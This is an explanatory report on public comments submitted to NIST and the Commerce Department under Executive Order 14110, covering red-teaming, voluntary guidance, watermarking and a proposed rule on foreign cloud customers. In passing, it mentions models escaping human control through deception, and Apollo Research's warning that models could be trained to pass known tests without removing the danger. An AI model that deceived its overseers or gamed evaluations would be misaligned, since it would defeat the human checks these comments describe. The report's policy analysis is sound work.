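# Public comments on the NIST and Commerce Department measures under Executive Order 14110

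## What the order required of Commerce and how the public could respond

Executive Order 14110 was President Joe Biden's main directive on artificial intelligence. Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. An executive order instructs federal agencies and has little direct power over private companies, so most of what Biden wanted from AI developers had to come through guidance and rules that agencies would write later. Much of that work fell to two Commerce Department agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary technical guidance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls and surveys of the defense industry.

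Between December 2023 and March 2025, NIST and BIS sought public comment on questions, draft guidance and draft rules in six rounds. NIST's list of commenters on the generative AI draft alone includes Amazon, the American Bankers Association, three music-industry associations, the AI safety group Apollo Research and an anonymous commenter. It is harder to tell whether the comments changed anything, partly because an agency can rewrite a sentence without explaining why, and partly because Trump revoked the order while one of the comment periods was still open.

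### The tasks in sections 4.1, 4.2, 4.5 and 11

Section 4.1 of President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave NIST 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to write guidelines for developing and deploying AI safely. These were to include a supplement applying its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to handling the risks of AI systems, to generative AI. Another would extend its Secure Software Development Framework to generative AI and to "dual-use foundation models", roughly the large general-purpose models that could help someone do serious damage. NIST also had to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, particularly in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to write guidelines for red-teaming, which is structured testing in which people try to make a system fail or do harm. The US AI Safety Institute, a unit within NIST, took up the guidelines on managing the risks of dual-use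 foundation models. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) was its first draft.

Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to impose the order's mandatory reporting requirements, and BIS did the work. Companies developing dual-use foundation models would have to report their training plans, who held the trained parameters and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests. Anyone with a very large computing cluster would have to report its location and computing power.

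The same section covered American companies that sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning rented computing, storage and networking on which customers run their own software. Biden wanted these providers to report foreign customers who used the rented machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. He also wanted them to make their foreign resellers verify who was opening accounts.

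Biden set a 90-day deadline, 28 January 2024, for both the company reports and the first cloud proposal. For the reports, BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. It described the survey in the Federal Register (2024) that September, when it proposed a permanent quarterly version, the reporting rule. For the cloud requirement, it went straight to a proposed regulation, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), or the cloud customer rule, published on 29 January.

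NIST's voluntary work was connected to BIS's compulsory work because Biden wanted the red-team results that companies reported to follow NIST's guidance once NIST had written it. The guidance could therefore have shaped what companies had to report, which gave developers a reason to take even the voluntary drafts seriously.

Section 4.5 concerned synthetic content, meaning images, video, audio and text that algorithms have generated or significantly altered. Commerce had 240 days to report on ways to trace where content came from, label it, detect fakes, and prevent generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. It then had another 180 days to issue guidance. In section 11(b), Biden asked the department to produce a plan within 270 days for working with other countries on AI standards. He assigned both tasks to the Secretary,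 and NIST drafted the documents.

In section 4.6, Biden also assigned the question of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, to Commerce's assistant secretary for communications and information, and expressly required a public consultation. He did not require one in sections 4.1, 4.5 or 11. Elsewhere in the order he asked agencies in general to take account of outside views "as feasible", but NIST itself chose to publish drafts and invite comments on them.

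### Which models the order had in view

Biden's order defines a dual-use foundation model by how it is built and what it can do. The developer must have trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which the model learns from raw data that people haven't labelled. It must have at least tens of billions of parameters and work across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform at a high level, or be easy to modify to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

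The definition gives three examples of such dangers:

- The model makes it substantially easier for people without expertise to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- It makes powerful cyberattacks possible by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, across many kinds of target.
- It makes it possible to escape human control or oversight through deception or concealment.

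These are examples, so a model that poses other serious risks could also meet the definition. Safeguards do not exempt a model, so a developer could not argue that its model falls outside the definition because the public version refuses dangerous requests.

The AI Safety Institute's drafts focused on misuse risk, the risk that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm. The weapons and cyberattack examples fit easily in that category, but escape from human control fits less well because a model could deceive its operators without any user intending harm.

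The capability half is also awkward to apply in advance, because a company can count a model's parameters before training but cannot be sure what the model will be able to do until somebody tests it. Biden avoided this problem for the reporting duties by setting provisional thresholds of computing power, which Commerce could later replace.

### Three kinds of notice and the timetable

An agency issues a request for information before any draft exists. It asks questions that nobody is required to answer, and it doesn't have to reply to the responses it receives. NIST (2023) limited each response to 25 pages and warned that it might not consider late ones.

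When NIST publishes draft voluntary guidance, the public can comment on the text. NIST may revise the draft in response, but the Administrative Procedure Act, the general federal statute on rulemaking, does not require it to answer comments on such guidance. The final version is not binding on companies, though a customer can require a supplier to follow it by contract.

A proposed rule is a draft of a binding regulation. The agency must normally take comments, consider the relevant ones and explain the basis of the final rule, although the Administrative Procedure Act has exemptions, including one for military and foreign affairs functions. An agency that never issues a final rule does not have to give this explanation, so it can leave all objections to the proposal unanswered.

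| Document | Opened | Closed | Binding or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST request for information | 21 December 2023 | 2 February 2024 | Neither (questions only) |
| Cloud customer rule (BIS) | 29 January 2024 | 29 April 2024 | Binding if made final |
| Four NIST drafts: generative AI, secure software development, synthetic content, global standards | 29 April 2024 | 2 June 2024 | Voluntary |
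| First draft on misuse risk (AI Safety Institute) | 26 July 2024 | 9 September 2024 | Voluntary |
| Reporting rule (BIS) | 11 September 2024 | 11 October 2024 | Binding if made final |
| Second draft on misuse risk (AI Safety Institute) | 15 January 2025 | 15 March 2025 | Voluntary |

The dates for the first misuse draft come from two sources outside the government. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) gives the release date, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology opened consultation on draft guidelines* gives the closing date. The dates for the other rounds come from the agencies' own notices.

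The time allowed for comment varied. Cloud companies had three months to study the customer rule, while AI developers had 30 days for the reporting rule. The four NIST drafts covered different subjects but shared one comment period, so an organisation with one policy officer would have had to choose among them. That period lasted 34 days from 29 April, when NIST posted the drafts on its website, but only 26 days from 7 May, when the formal notice, NIST (2024), appeared in the Federal Register.

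Each round has a docket, the numbered public file that holds the agency's notice and the comments on it. The docket for the request for information is easy to miss because NIST gave two numbers for it. NIST used NIST-2023-0309 in the original notice, but NIST-2023-0009 in its *Reminder to Submit Comments by 2/2/2024* and in the notice of May 2024.

### The revocation and what it left standing

Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he took office. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it among 78 revoked orders and memoranda. Trump also told the heads of the White House's domestic and economic policy councils to review what agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend those actions as appropriate.

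Three days later, Trump's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) directed his advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security to review everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order. They were to identify actions that might obstruct a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so. If that could not be done immediately, they were to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed.

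Trump did not name any NIST or BIS document in either order, and he did not cancel them as a group. Each had to go through review. The AI Safety Institute had opened the second misuse draft for comment five days before the revocation, with a deadline almost two months after it. Later in 2025 the institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Most of the measures also had some legal basis besides Biden's order. NIST cited both the order and 15 U.S.C. 272, the statute that sets out the agency's functions, in its notices. It could keep writing voluntary guidance without a president's instruction.

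BIS drew its power to demand reports from the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information on whether American industry can support the national defense. An older order, Executive Order 13603, had delegated that power to Commerce, and Trump left that order in place. BIS could therefore still survey AI companies after January 2025, though it was no longer instructed to.

For the cloud customer rule, BIS drew on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives presidents economic powers in a declared emergency, and on two executive orders. The duty to check foreign customers' identities came from a cybersecurity order of January 2021, which Trump also left in place. The duty to report foreign customers' AI training runs came from Biden's order. A later administration could therefore finish the identity-check requirement under the existing mandate, but would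 need a new mandate, or at least a new argument, for the AI reports.

### Judging whether a comment had influence

Outsiders cannot see officials decide to change a text, so they have to rely on what the agencies published, which provides three grades of evidence.

The strongest is a credited change, where the agency itself states that comments caused it. In the NIST's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* (2025)|

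, for instance, the AI Safety Institute described the second misuse draft as including "changes based on the previous round of public comment". NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* likewise credits feedback from more than 70 experts. Credit can be very general, though. NIST wrote in May 2024 that responses to its request for information had informed three of its four drafts, which establishes that staff used the responses but does not tie any passage to any of them. (For the fourth draft, on secure software development, NIST credited a workshop.)

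A matching change, where the new text does what a commenter asked but the agency does not say why, is weaker evidence of the comment's influence. The commenter may have persuaded the agency, but the agency may also have already planned the change, or another department may have privately asked for it. A commenter's claim of success does not establish the cause. The AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies and research institutions, states that NIST adopted many of its recommendations on misuse risk, but these count only as matching changes unless NIST confirms the connection.

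Commerce did not adopt every request. Before it proposed the cloud customer rule, BIS had received 21 comments on an earlier notice, and some of those commenters wanted no exemptions from the identity checks. BIS had evidently read the objection but proposed an exemption procedure anyway, explaining that it wanted a way to exempt providers when warranted.

Matching is least informative when commenters disagree. In that earlier round, many wanted BIS to define a US cloud provider as broadly as possible and others wanted a narrow definition, so almost any wording would have matched somebody's request. BIS wrote only that its proposal reflected "consideration of all relevant comments", without crediting any particular commenter.

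## The December 2023 request for information

Influence is harder to trace in NIST's request for information than in the other five rounds, because NIST had not yet written a draft for anyone to change. But the responses show what companies, researchers and state governments wanted before NIST committed to any wording.

### What NIST asked

NIST grouped its questions under three headings. The first, on AI safety and security, was by far the longest. For the generative AI supplement to its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST asked which risks to cover, which industry practices already worked and what skills companies need to manage the risks. It asked how to divide responsibility among a model's developer, the business that deploys it and the person who uses it. The harms it mentioned included political repression, interference with democratic institutions and gender-based violence. It also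 asked what should count as an "incident", how companies should disclose one, and whether there could be checks before an application reaches the public.

NIST asked about evaluation, including benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) and ways to measure how much a model adds to the weapons and cyberattack dangers named in the order. It also listed bias, accessibility and human rights as evaluation topics. NIST asked how to compare an AI system with other AI systems and with the way people already do the job, and it suggested randomised trials on human subjects as one method.

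The red-teaming questions were more practical. NIST asked when red-teaming is worth doing, who should be on the team, and whether a small company could afford it. It also asked how a developer could give outsiders access without exposing trade secrets or private data, and what the testers should examine, since a bare model, a finished product and a product in use can each behave differently.

NIST's questions under the second heading, synthetic content, covered the tasks in Biden's order and also how easily someone could defeat each technique. Its questions under the third, global standards, ranged from terminology to how standards affect trade and competition.

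NIST said it was most interested in "specific and actionable" information. It refused to accept confidential material, so a company with private test results had to publish them or leave them out. That must have limited what NIST could learn about the newest models through the request. FedScoop's *NIST seeks public input on its AI executive order requirements* describes a separate consortium for which NIST had begun recruiting members a month earlier, and which NIST called essential to its work under the order. Advice from those members could have reached the drafts without appearing in the docket.

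The deadline was 2 February 2024, six weeks after publication, with Christmas and New Year in between. Twelve trade groups asked for 60 more days in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition Multi Trade NIST Extension Request* (2024), citing the holidays and the complexity of the questions. They did not get the extension. A new deadline in early April would have left NIST less than four weeks before it released its drafts, though the government had set that timetable itself. Eight of the twelve groups still filed comments by the original date.

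### Who answered

NIST's list of submissions has 242 entries. Of these, 160 are from organisations, 69 are from people who gave a name and 13 are anonymous. The table groups the organisations by their main activity and counts each entry once.

| Group | Entries | Who they include |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of large generative models | 12 | Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Salesforce, Stability AI |
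| Trade associations | 22 | Business Roundtable, TechNet, American Bankers Association |
| Organisations focused on severe AI risks | 10 | Apollo Research, Center for AI Safety, SecureBio |
| Civil-liberties and digital-rights groups | 8 | Access Now, Center for Democracy & Technology, Electronic Privacy Information Center |
| Other campaign groups | 10 | Greenpeace USA, National Nurses United, National Center on Sexual Exploitation |
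| Creators' associations | 1 | Three music-industry associations, filing together |
| State and city officials | 2 | Twenty states, filing together; New York City's technology office |
| Universities, think tanks and research institutes | 22 | RAND, Data & Society, University of Colorado Boulder |
| Other companies and organisations | 73 | Palantir, Cleveland Clinic, Truepic |
| Named individuals | 69 | |
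| Anonymous | 13 | |

Some of the sorting is a matter of judgment. Hugging Face, for example, is better known for hosting other people's models than for training its own, and the Center for American Progress could count as a campaign group instead of a think tank. Reclassifying such cases would change most rows by only two or three.

Entries also do not correspond one-to-one with respondents. Checkfor.ai appears twice, one person could have sent several of the anonymous comments, and 20 states share a single entry. The count for creators is probably too low, because NIST did not record occupations and an illustrator who wrote in her own name would be counted as an individual. Some organisations may also be counted as individuals. The American Action Forum, a think tank, published its comments but does not appear on the list under its own name.

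More than 170 of the entries are dated 2 February, the deadline. Another 12 are dated later, including those of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the law firm DLA Piper. NIST listed these despite its warning about late submissions, but the listing does not show that anyone used them. NIST dated one joint entry January 2023, which is nine months before Biden signed the order and presumably a mistake for January 2024.

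Businesses and their associations clearly outnumber the rights and safety groups, but the totals are a poor measure of how much each group's views counted. NIST was collecting technical information, so a detailed submission from one laboratory could be more useful than a dozen letters of general support.

### Who should test the models, and with what access

The developers, evaluators and researchers who discussed red-teaming at length all supported it. They disagreed about how independent the testers should be of the company and how much access to the model they should have.

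In its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, described how it already used outside experts to test its models. It recruited people in fields such as law and medicine, screened them for conflicts of interest, and gave them versions of a model from different stages of development. Some of these versions lacked the full set of safety measures, because OpenAI wanted to know what the model could do without them. The findings informed its safeguards and sometimes its decisions about releasing a feature. OpenAI expected businesses that built products on its models to do their own further testing, since a model can pose different risks in different products.

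Apollo Research, a start-up that tests AI systems for deception, argued that independent testers should not work for the developer or be beholden to it in any other way, and that the developer should not know their methods. Apollo warned that a developer who knew them might train its model to pass those particular tests, perhaps unintentionally, without removing the underlying danger. It cited the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, after which investigators found that much of the responsibility for checking safety had in effect passed to the manufacturer.

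The comparison supports the case for independent testing, but an outside tester with a poor test can also give false reassurance. Apollo conceded that when evaluators fail to find a dangerous ability, they often can't tell whether the model lacks it or the experiment was flawed.

Apollo cared so much about access because of that problem. Some tests only require sending a model questions and reading its answers, as any customer can. Others require fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further. A tester might fine-tune a model to be manipulative to see how good at manipulation it could become, or fine-tune it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. Apollo also wanted versions with no safeguards at all, because when a model refuses a task, testers can't tell whether it is incapable of the task or trained to decline it. It also wanted several sizes of the same model, which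 would help testers predict what the next model might do.

Giving outside testers access to a model exposes a company's most valuable property, so Apollo proposed a secure platform on which the tester cannot copy the model and the developer cannot watch the tests. If built, the platform would address both theft and gaming of the tests. It would help less with another difficulty, which OpenAI raised. Getting a model to show its full abilities takes a deep understanding of how it works, so OpenAI wanted evaluators to work closely with AI experts. Those experts could come from outside the developer, which would make the two positions compatible, but the developer's engineers will often know the model best, and Apollo wanted to keep them away from the tests.

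Two other responses took positions close to Apollo's. Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, wrote *Response to the RFI related to NIST's assignments under the Executive Order* in a personal capacity. They wanted red teams to include both insiders and outsiders. They argued that developers should not make decisions about powerful models alone, because those decisions affect everyone, and that outsiders are needed to hold companies to account as well as to find faults. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS)'s *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (2024) asked for outside testers to have enough access, independence, expertise and resources to do the job.

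Before the order was issued, Anthropic had gone further in *Charting a Path to AI Accountability*, a comment to another Commerce Department agency that proposed making external red-teaming mandatory before release. The comment suggested that either a central body such as NIST or a wider group of researchers could do the testing.

The security industry had a separate concern about what "red-teaming" covers. In cybersecurity, a red team attacks a system to find weaknesses that a real attacker could use. AI companies had stretched the term to include, for instance, checking whether a chatbot gives biased answers. According to *Security group weighs in on testing, red-teaming aspects of NIST role* (Mitchell, 2024), the Hacking Policy Council, whose members work in security research, emphasised the distinction between security and non-security testing. The two kinds of testing need different people,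 so guidance that treated them as one could lead a company to use the wrong team.

OpenAI and Apollo agreed that red-teaming can establish that a model is capable of something harmful, but does not measure how often the harm would occur in ordinary use. Apollo wanted benchmarks to measure that frequency, while OpenAI proposed building larger sets of test cases from the examples that red-teamers find. Apollo also reasonably asked NIST to standardise the definitions, because researchers from different traditions were using the same words for different things. Gruetzemacher et al. (2024), in *NIST AI EO RFI Comments*, distinguished an established school of testing that certifies systems by careful measurement from a newer one, derived from cybersecurity, that looks for unexpected dangers.

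Some of these respondents had money at stake. Apollo's business was evaluation, and HackerOne, which submitted *RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2024), provides adversarial testing. Guidance recommending outside testers would bring both of them customers. Developers would have to pay for the tests and give outsiders access to their models. Each side recommended the arrangement that suited it, though that doesn't make its arguments wrong.

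### Voluntary guidance and the existing framework

Business groups wanted NIST to extend the AI Risk Management Framework instead of starting again. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *240202 Comments RFI Artificial Intelligence NIST* (2024) warned several times against a "one-size-fits-all" approach. The Chamber argued that the risk of an AI tool depends on how it is used, that existing laws on privacy, security and intellectual property already apply, and that small companies do not have the staff or money of large ones. It also asked a question about red-teaming that the testers had not addressed, which was how far a business that buys an AI product can rely on tests the vendor has already done.

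Business Roundtable (2024), which represents more than 200 chief executives, made a similar request in milder terms. It wanted guidelines that apply broadly where possible, with room to adapt them to particular uses. It asked NIST to explain how the work under the order fit with the AI guidance it had already published, and urged the agency to take the time it needed despite the order's deadlines. These requests are reasonable, but if flexible guidance lets each company decide what its circumstances require, outsiders have little basis for saying that a company has done too little.

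Schuett and colleagues at GovAI agreed that burdens should be proportionate, but they took this to mean light duties for most developers and extensive ones for the makers of dual-use foundation models. They suggested using the computing power used in training and the number of people affected as rough guides to a model's impact. They also wanted the most capable developers to publish safety policies, as Anthropic and OpenAI had already done. They called those two companies' policies insufficient but a step in the right direction.

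The most demanding part of their proposal concerned how a company should decide whether to release a model. The company would start with fixed rules, such as requiring certain safeguards for any model that passes a certain test of dangerous ability. These rules are clear, and a developer can control whether it follows them. But a model that complies may still pose an unacceptable risk, and the rules can leave out dangers nobody thought to test for. So the company would also estimate the likelihood and severity of particular disasters and compare the result with a limit set in advance. In their example, a developer would release a model only if it raised the chance of a biological attack on American soil by no more than 0.1%.

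Schuett and colleagues borrowed this combination from nuclear power, where operators must follow detailed regulations and also keep the estimated risk of a radiation leak below 1 in 100,000 a year. But the nuclear industry has decades of data on reactors and their components, and nobody had comparable data for AI-assisted terrorism. Schuett and colleagues accepted that the methods were immature but thought a rough estimate was still better than none, which is probably right for a company's internal discussions. Using such an estimate to decide whether to release a model is harder to defend, because a developer that wants to release it could choose assumptions that put the figure just under the limit.

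Apollo Research also wanted to begin with voluntary standards, mainly because they would be quicker, and to review them about once a year. But it doubted that companies would bear the cost of following guidance without getting something in return. It suggested incentives such as access to government contracts, or a presumption that a company following the standard has complied with the relevant regulation. This is a middle position, since a standard that companies must meet to win government contracts is not fully voluntary.

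Utah Attorney General Sean Reyes led the sharpest opposition, a joint letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that the attorneys general of 19 other states also signed. All 20 were Republicans, according to Route Fifty's *States clash over what responsible AI looks like* (2024). They said they shared the goal of safe AI but objected that Biden was pursuing it without Congress.

They argued that the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to make the reports compulsory, lets a president order the production of materials for military defense but not supervise the development of a new technology. Fox News reported that they called the reporting requirements "merely a pretext" for finding out who was developing models and pressing those developers to suit the administration. They feared that officials would use the fight against "disinformation" to censor models' output, and that the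 compliance burden would protect the largest technology companies from competition.

NIST was a slightly odd target for much of this, because BIS was responsible for the compulsory reports. But NIST's guidance could shape the red-team results in those reports, so the states had some reason to worry about what it would recommend. Their censorship complaint has a weaker basis in the request. NIST asked about interference with democratic institutions and about labelling synthetic content, but it did not use the word "disinformation", and it also asked how standards for data could reflect freedom of expression.

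Apart from the states, respondents who wanted more from NIST and those who wanted less could mostly accept voluntary guidance built on the existing framework. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), which covers more than 80 comments on a later NIST request about AI agents, lists as its first takeaway that commenters still wanted to extend the existing regime rather than build a new one.

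Commenters also disagreed little about international standards. The Chamber wanted them harmonised so that companies could sell the same product everywhere. Schuett and colleagues wanted NIST to work with European standards bodies in particular, because they expected American developers to build to the EU's rules anyway rather than maintain two versions of a model.

### Present harms and severe risks

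NIST's list of questions covered both discrimination and biological weapons, but respondents tended to write about one or the other, according to their expertise. Schuett and colleagues wrote only about dual-use foundation models and wanted developers to describe in detail how such a model might contribute to a weapons attack, a large cyberattack or a loss of human control. The Future of Life Institute's *Response to Request for Information* (2024) asked for minimum criteria for unacceptable risks and for attention to military uses.

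Others gave priority to existing harms or to people's rights. The Center for American Progress' *CAP Comment Recommends Key Risk Mitigation Strategies* (2024) concentrated on harms from generative AI, which the think tank expected to spread faster than earlier technologies had. Data & Society's *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024), citing a letter to NIST from the House science committee, said that AI safety methods, and claims about the technology itself, were contested and lacked scientific validity. The research institute wanted NIST to build agreement on methods that were empirically sound and protected people's rights.

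OpenAI supplied the most concrete evidence on a severe risk. It had run a study in which biology experts and students worked on tasks related to creating a biological threat. It randomly assigned half of them to use the internet and their own knowledge, and the other half to also use GPT-4, its most advanced model at the time. GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement, too small to be conclusive. Without the comparison group, researchers might have attributed to GPT-4 information that participants could have found online. OpenAI concluded that evaluators should measure what a model adds to existing tools, which is often called marginal risk.

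The result could encourage people who thought the severe risks were exaggerated, but it applied to one model at one time. OpenAI pointed out that nobody knew how much access to information would have to improve before the danger became significantly greater, and that new technologies might make the same information more useful to an attacker. The study was also expensive because it needed security and many participants. If every new model required a trial like this, only the richest developers could afford to test, and even they would have to choose which dangers to examine.

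The dispute was largely about priorities. Hardly anyone argued that NIST should ignore bias or biological weapons. Schuett and colleagues wanted developers to test for both bias and dangerous abilities, and thought a model deserved more scrutiny for bias if it would inform decisions about very large numbers of people. But NIST had to produce its main guidelines by July 2024, and covering one problem in more depth left less room for others.

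Apollo proposed that a government agency, perhaps NIST, collect reports of harm and near misses from AI systems in use, much as the Food and Drug Administration monitors medicines after they go on sale. This could have served both camps. The reports would document harms that people were already suffering. They would also provide a check on the evaluators' work, because a serious incident that no test had predicted would be a reason to change the tests. Schuett and colleagues also asked for incident reporting to the authorities.

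### How far to rely on watermarks

OpenAI went through the weaknesses of three ways to identify AI-generated content. A watermark is a pattern hidden in an image, video or sound recording that only software can detect. Cropping or resizing the file may destroy the watermark. A classifier, a model trained to recognise AI output, needs no cooperation from whoever made the image, but it sometimes makes mistakes, such as labelling a human artist's work as AI-generated. Metadata is a signed record of the file's origin, attached to the file.

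OpenAI had announced in January 2024 that it would attach metadata to images from its DALL·E 3 generator, using a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). It told NIST that anyone could remove the metadata fairly easily and that social media platforms commonly stripped it by default. The company was also testing a classifier that recognised only DALL·E images. It had not committed to watermarks, and it noted that people who wanted to deceive could switch to a model that didn't use them.

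Schuett and colleagues knew of these problems but were more optimistic. They agreed that metadata is easy to lose, since a screenshot removes it, and that it suits people who want to prove that something is authentic, such as journalists. They therefore wanted watermarks as well. They considered watermarking reasonably mature for images, audio and video, though much less so for text, and expected it to work well enough to be worthwhile. They suspected that companies had held back partly for fear of a competitive disadvantage. If so, NIST guidance could help by encouraging them all to act at the same time.

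The two submissions disagree more about what would count as success than about the technology. A watermark that survives ordinary sharing would let a platform label a great deal of AI-generated material, most of which comes from people who aren't trying to hide anything, but it would do little against a determined propagandist. If only some AI-generated images are labelled, viewers who get used to seeing labels may also assume that an unlabelled image is real. OpenAI warned against that assumption for its own images.

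The Chamber made no technical recommendation and called for further discussion, saying that developers could not solve the problem alone. OpenAI made the same point more specifically, saying that a watermark or metadata record is of little use to the public unless platforms check for it and display the result. Biden's order gave NIST no power to require platforms to do this.

The April 2024 drafts most clearly match these requests on outside testing. In May 2024, BSA, the software industry's trade association, asked NIST to revise the generative AI draft's recommendations on independent audits and to tailor those on red-teaming (BSA, 2024), so the draft evidently contained some version of the outside testing that Apollo, IAPS and the GovAI researchers had asked for.

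## The proposed rule on foreign customers of cloud providers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposed cloud customer rule four days before the deadline for NIST's request for information. The rule would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and to tell the department when one of them trained an AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Unlike NIST's guidance, the proposal carried penalties. A company that broke the rule could owe $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was larger. Someone who broke it wilfully could go to prison for up to 20 years.

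### The two executive orders behind it

The plan for identity checks is older than Biden's AI order. Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers, on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. A hacker can rent a server, use it to steal data or attack a power company, and move to another one before investigators get the legal papers they need to identify the customer. Foreign resellers make the search harder because they might not keep track of who their customers are. Trump told Commerce to propose rules that would make American providers verify foreign customers, with a procedure for exempting some providers and a power to cut off dangerous customers.

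Biden's October 2023 order added the reporting requirement for AI training. It also required Commerce to make American cloud providers responsible for identity checks by their foreign resellers.

Both orders relied on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Barack Obama declared in 2015. In the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), Biden told Congress that his AI order took additional steps to deal with that emergency. Four days before leaving office, in the White House's *Message to the Congress on Strengthening and Promoting Innovation* (2025), he still described the emergency as amended by Trump's 2021 order. The emergency allowed the presidents to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives a president power only over dealings that involve foreigners, and BIS needed to stay within that limit.

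### Who would have had to comply

A provider was any "US person" offering infrastructure as a service. US persons included American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. An American company that resold another company's computing also counted as a provider. A foreign reseller was any foreign person who opened an account to pass some or all of the service to someone else. An American company's foreign subsidiary was not a provider, but under BIS's definitions it might have been a foreign reseller if it resold its parent's service.

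BIS defined the service broadly to include free trials, whole machines rented to one customer, and machines shared among many customers.

In its explanation of the rule, BIS also included content delivery networks (which keep copies of websites close to their readers), proxy services (which relay internet traffic), and domain name resolution (which turns a web address into a machine's numerical address). These do not fit well among services on which customers run their own software, since the customer of a domain name resolver normally runs none on it. BIS left out domain name registration because registrars do not supply computing.

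BIS estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The higher figure included all 1,812 U.S. telecommunications resellers in addition to a core group of 25 providers, though BIS acknowledged that most resellers probably did not sell cloud services. It knew that four large providers dominated the market but had little idea how many small ones there were.

### Checking a customer

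Each provider would have written its own customer identification program, suited to its size and the risks of its business. BIS set the minimum information that the provider had to obtain from a foreign customer:

- the full legal or business name
- an address, and the places from which the customer would use the service
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet
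- an email address and a telephone number
- the internet addresses from which the customer reached or managed the account, with dates and times

A provider would have had to collect the last item while the customer was using the account, even though BIS listed it among the information to obtain before opening the account. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owned at least 25% of it or exercised substantial control over it.

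The provider would then have to verify the identities of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who they were. It could use documents, other methods or both, and BIS did not specify which documents would be acceptable. The provider's program would also have to set out when it would refuse an account, what a customer could do while the checks continued, and how a legitimate customer who failed them could resolve the problem. The provider would have to keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

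The rule was not meant to cover American customers, but a provider cannot know that a customer is American without asking. BIS was inconsistent about how much providers had to ask. In its explanation of the rule, it expected them to collect the minimum information from every prospective customer and verify only the foreign ones. In the text of the regulation, it required the detailed list of information only for foreign customers, but still called for "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be American.

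### Certification, exemptions and special measures

Once a year, each provider would certify to Commerce that it had reviewed its program and updated it for new services and new threats. It would state how many customers it had, name its foreign resellers, and describe how it detected malicious activity and large AI training runs. It would also report how many foreign customers it could not verify, what it was doing about them, and when it would close their accounts if verification kept failing. The provider would file certifications for its foreign resellers too. Commerce could demand a copy of any identification program within ten days. BIS expected to give companies about a year to comply after a final rule.

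A provider could apply for an exemption by setting up an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program, which would focus more on detecting bad behaviour than false identities. The provider would list warning signs, such as suspicious personal details or unusual account activity, and watch for them. It could respond by suspending the account or notifying the police, for instance. The Secretary of Commerce would consult the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs before deciding whether the program was good enough, and would also consider whether the company cooperated voluntarily with investigators and shared threat information through a consortium. The exemption would not cover the AI training reports, and the Secretary could revoke it at any time.

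BIS also proposed two "special measures." The first would let the Secretary ban or set conditions on accounts held by customers in a foreign jurisdiction where a significant number of people were offering or obtaining American cloud services for malicious use. The second would let the Secretary do the same to accounts held by a particular foreign person with a pattern of such conduct.

The power over whole jurisdictions was by far the more drastic, because it could shut out honest businesses because of their location. But the Secretary would have to consider the harm to American providers and to legitimate trade, and a measure would lapse after 365 days unless Commerce extended it. The proposal was unclear about timing. BIS wrote in its explanation that a determination would take effect 30 days after publication, but the regulation's text gave providers at least 180 days before they had to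 act.

### Reporting AI training

The proposed rule required a provider to report when it knew of a transaction that resulted, or could result, in a foreign person training a large AI model with capabilities useful in malicious cyber activity. Such a model would meet the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model or have other "technical parameters of concern", and could also help with tasks such as finding software flaws, tricking people into revealing passwords, choosing targets or spreading disinformation.

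BIS left the technical conditions, which might include an amount of computing power, to later interpretive rules. Biden's order had set a provisional threshold, but BIS did not include a figure in its definition. Companies therefore had to comment on a reporting duty without knowing which models would trigger it.

"Knowledge" also included awareness that something was highly probable, and officials could infer it if a company had deliberately avoided learning the facts. In one of BIS's examples, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits. Although this is not a rental in the ordinary sense, the American company must report the transaction if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train such a model.

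The report would not have stopped the training. BIS could ask follow-up questions, but it did not propose that the customer obtain a license.

### A start-up that rents through a reseller

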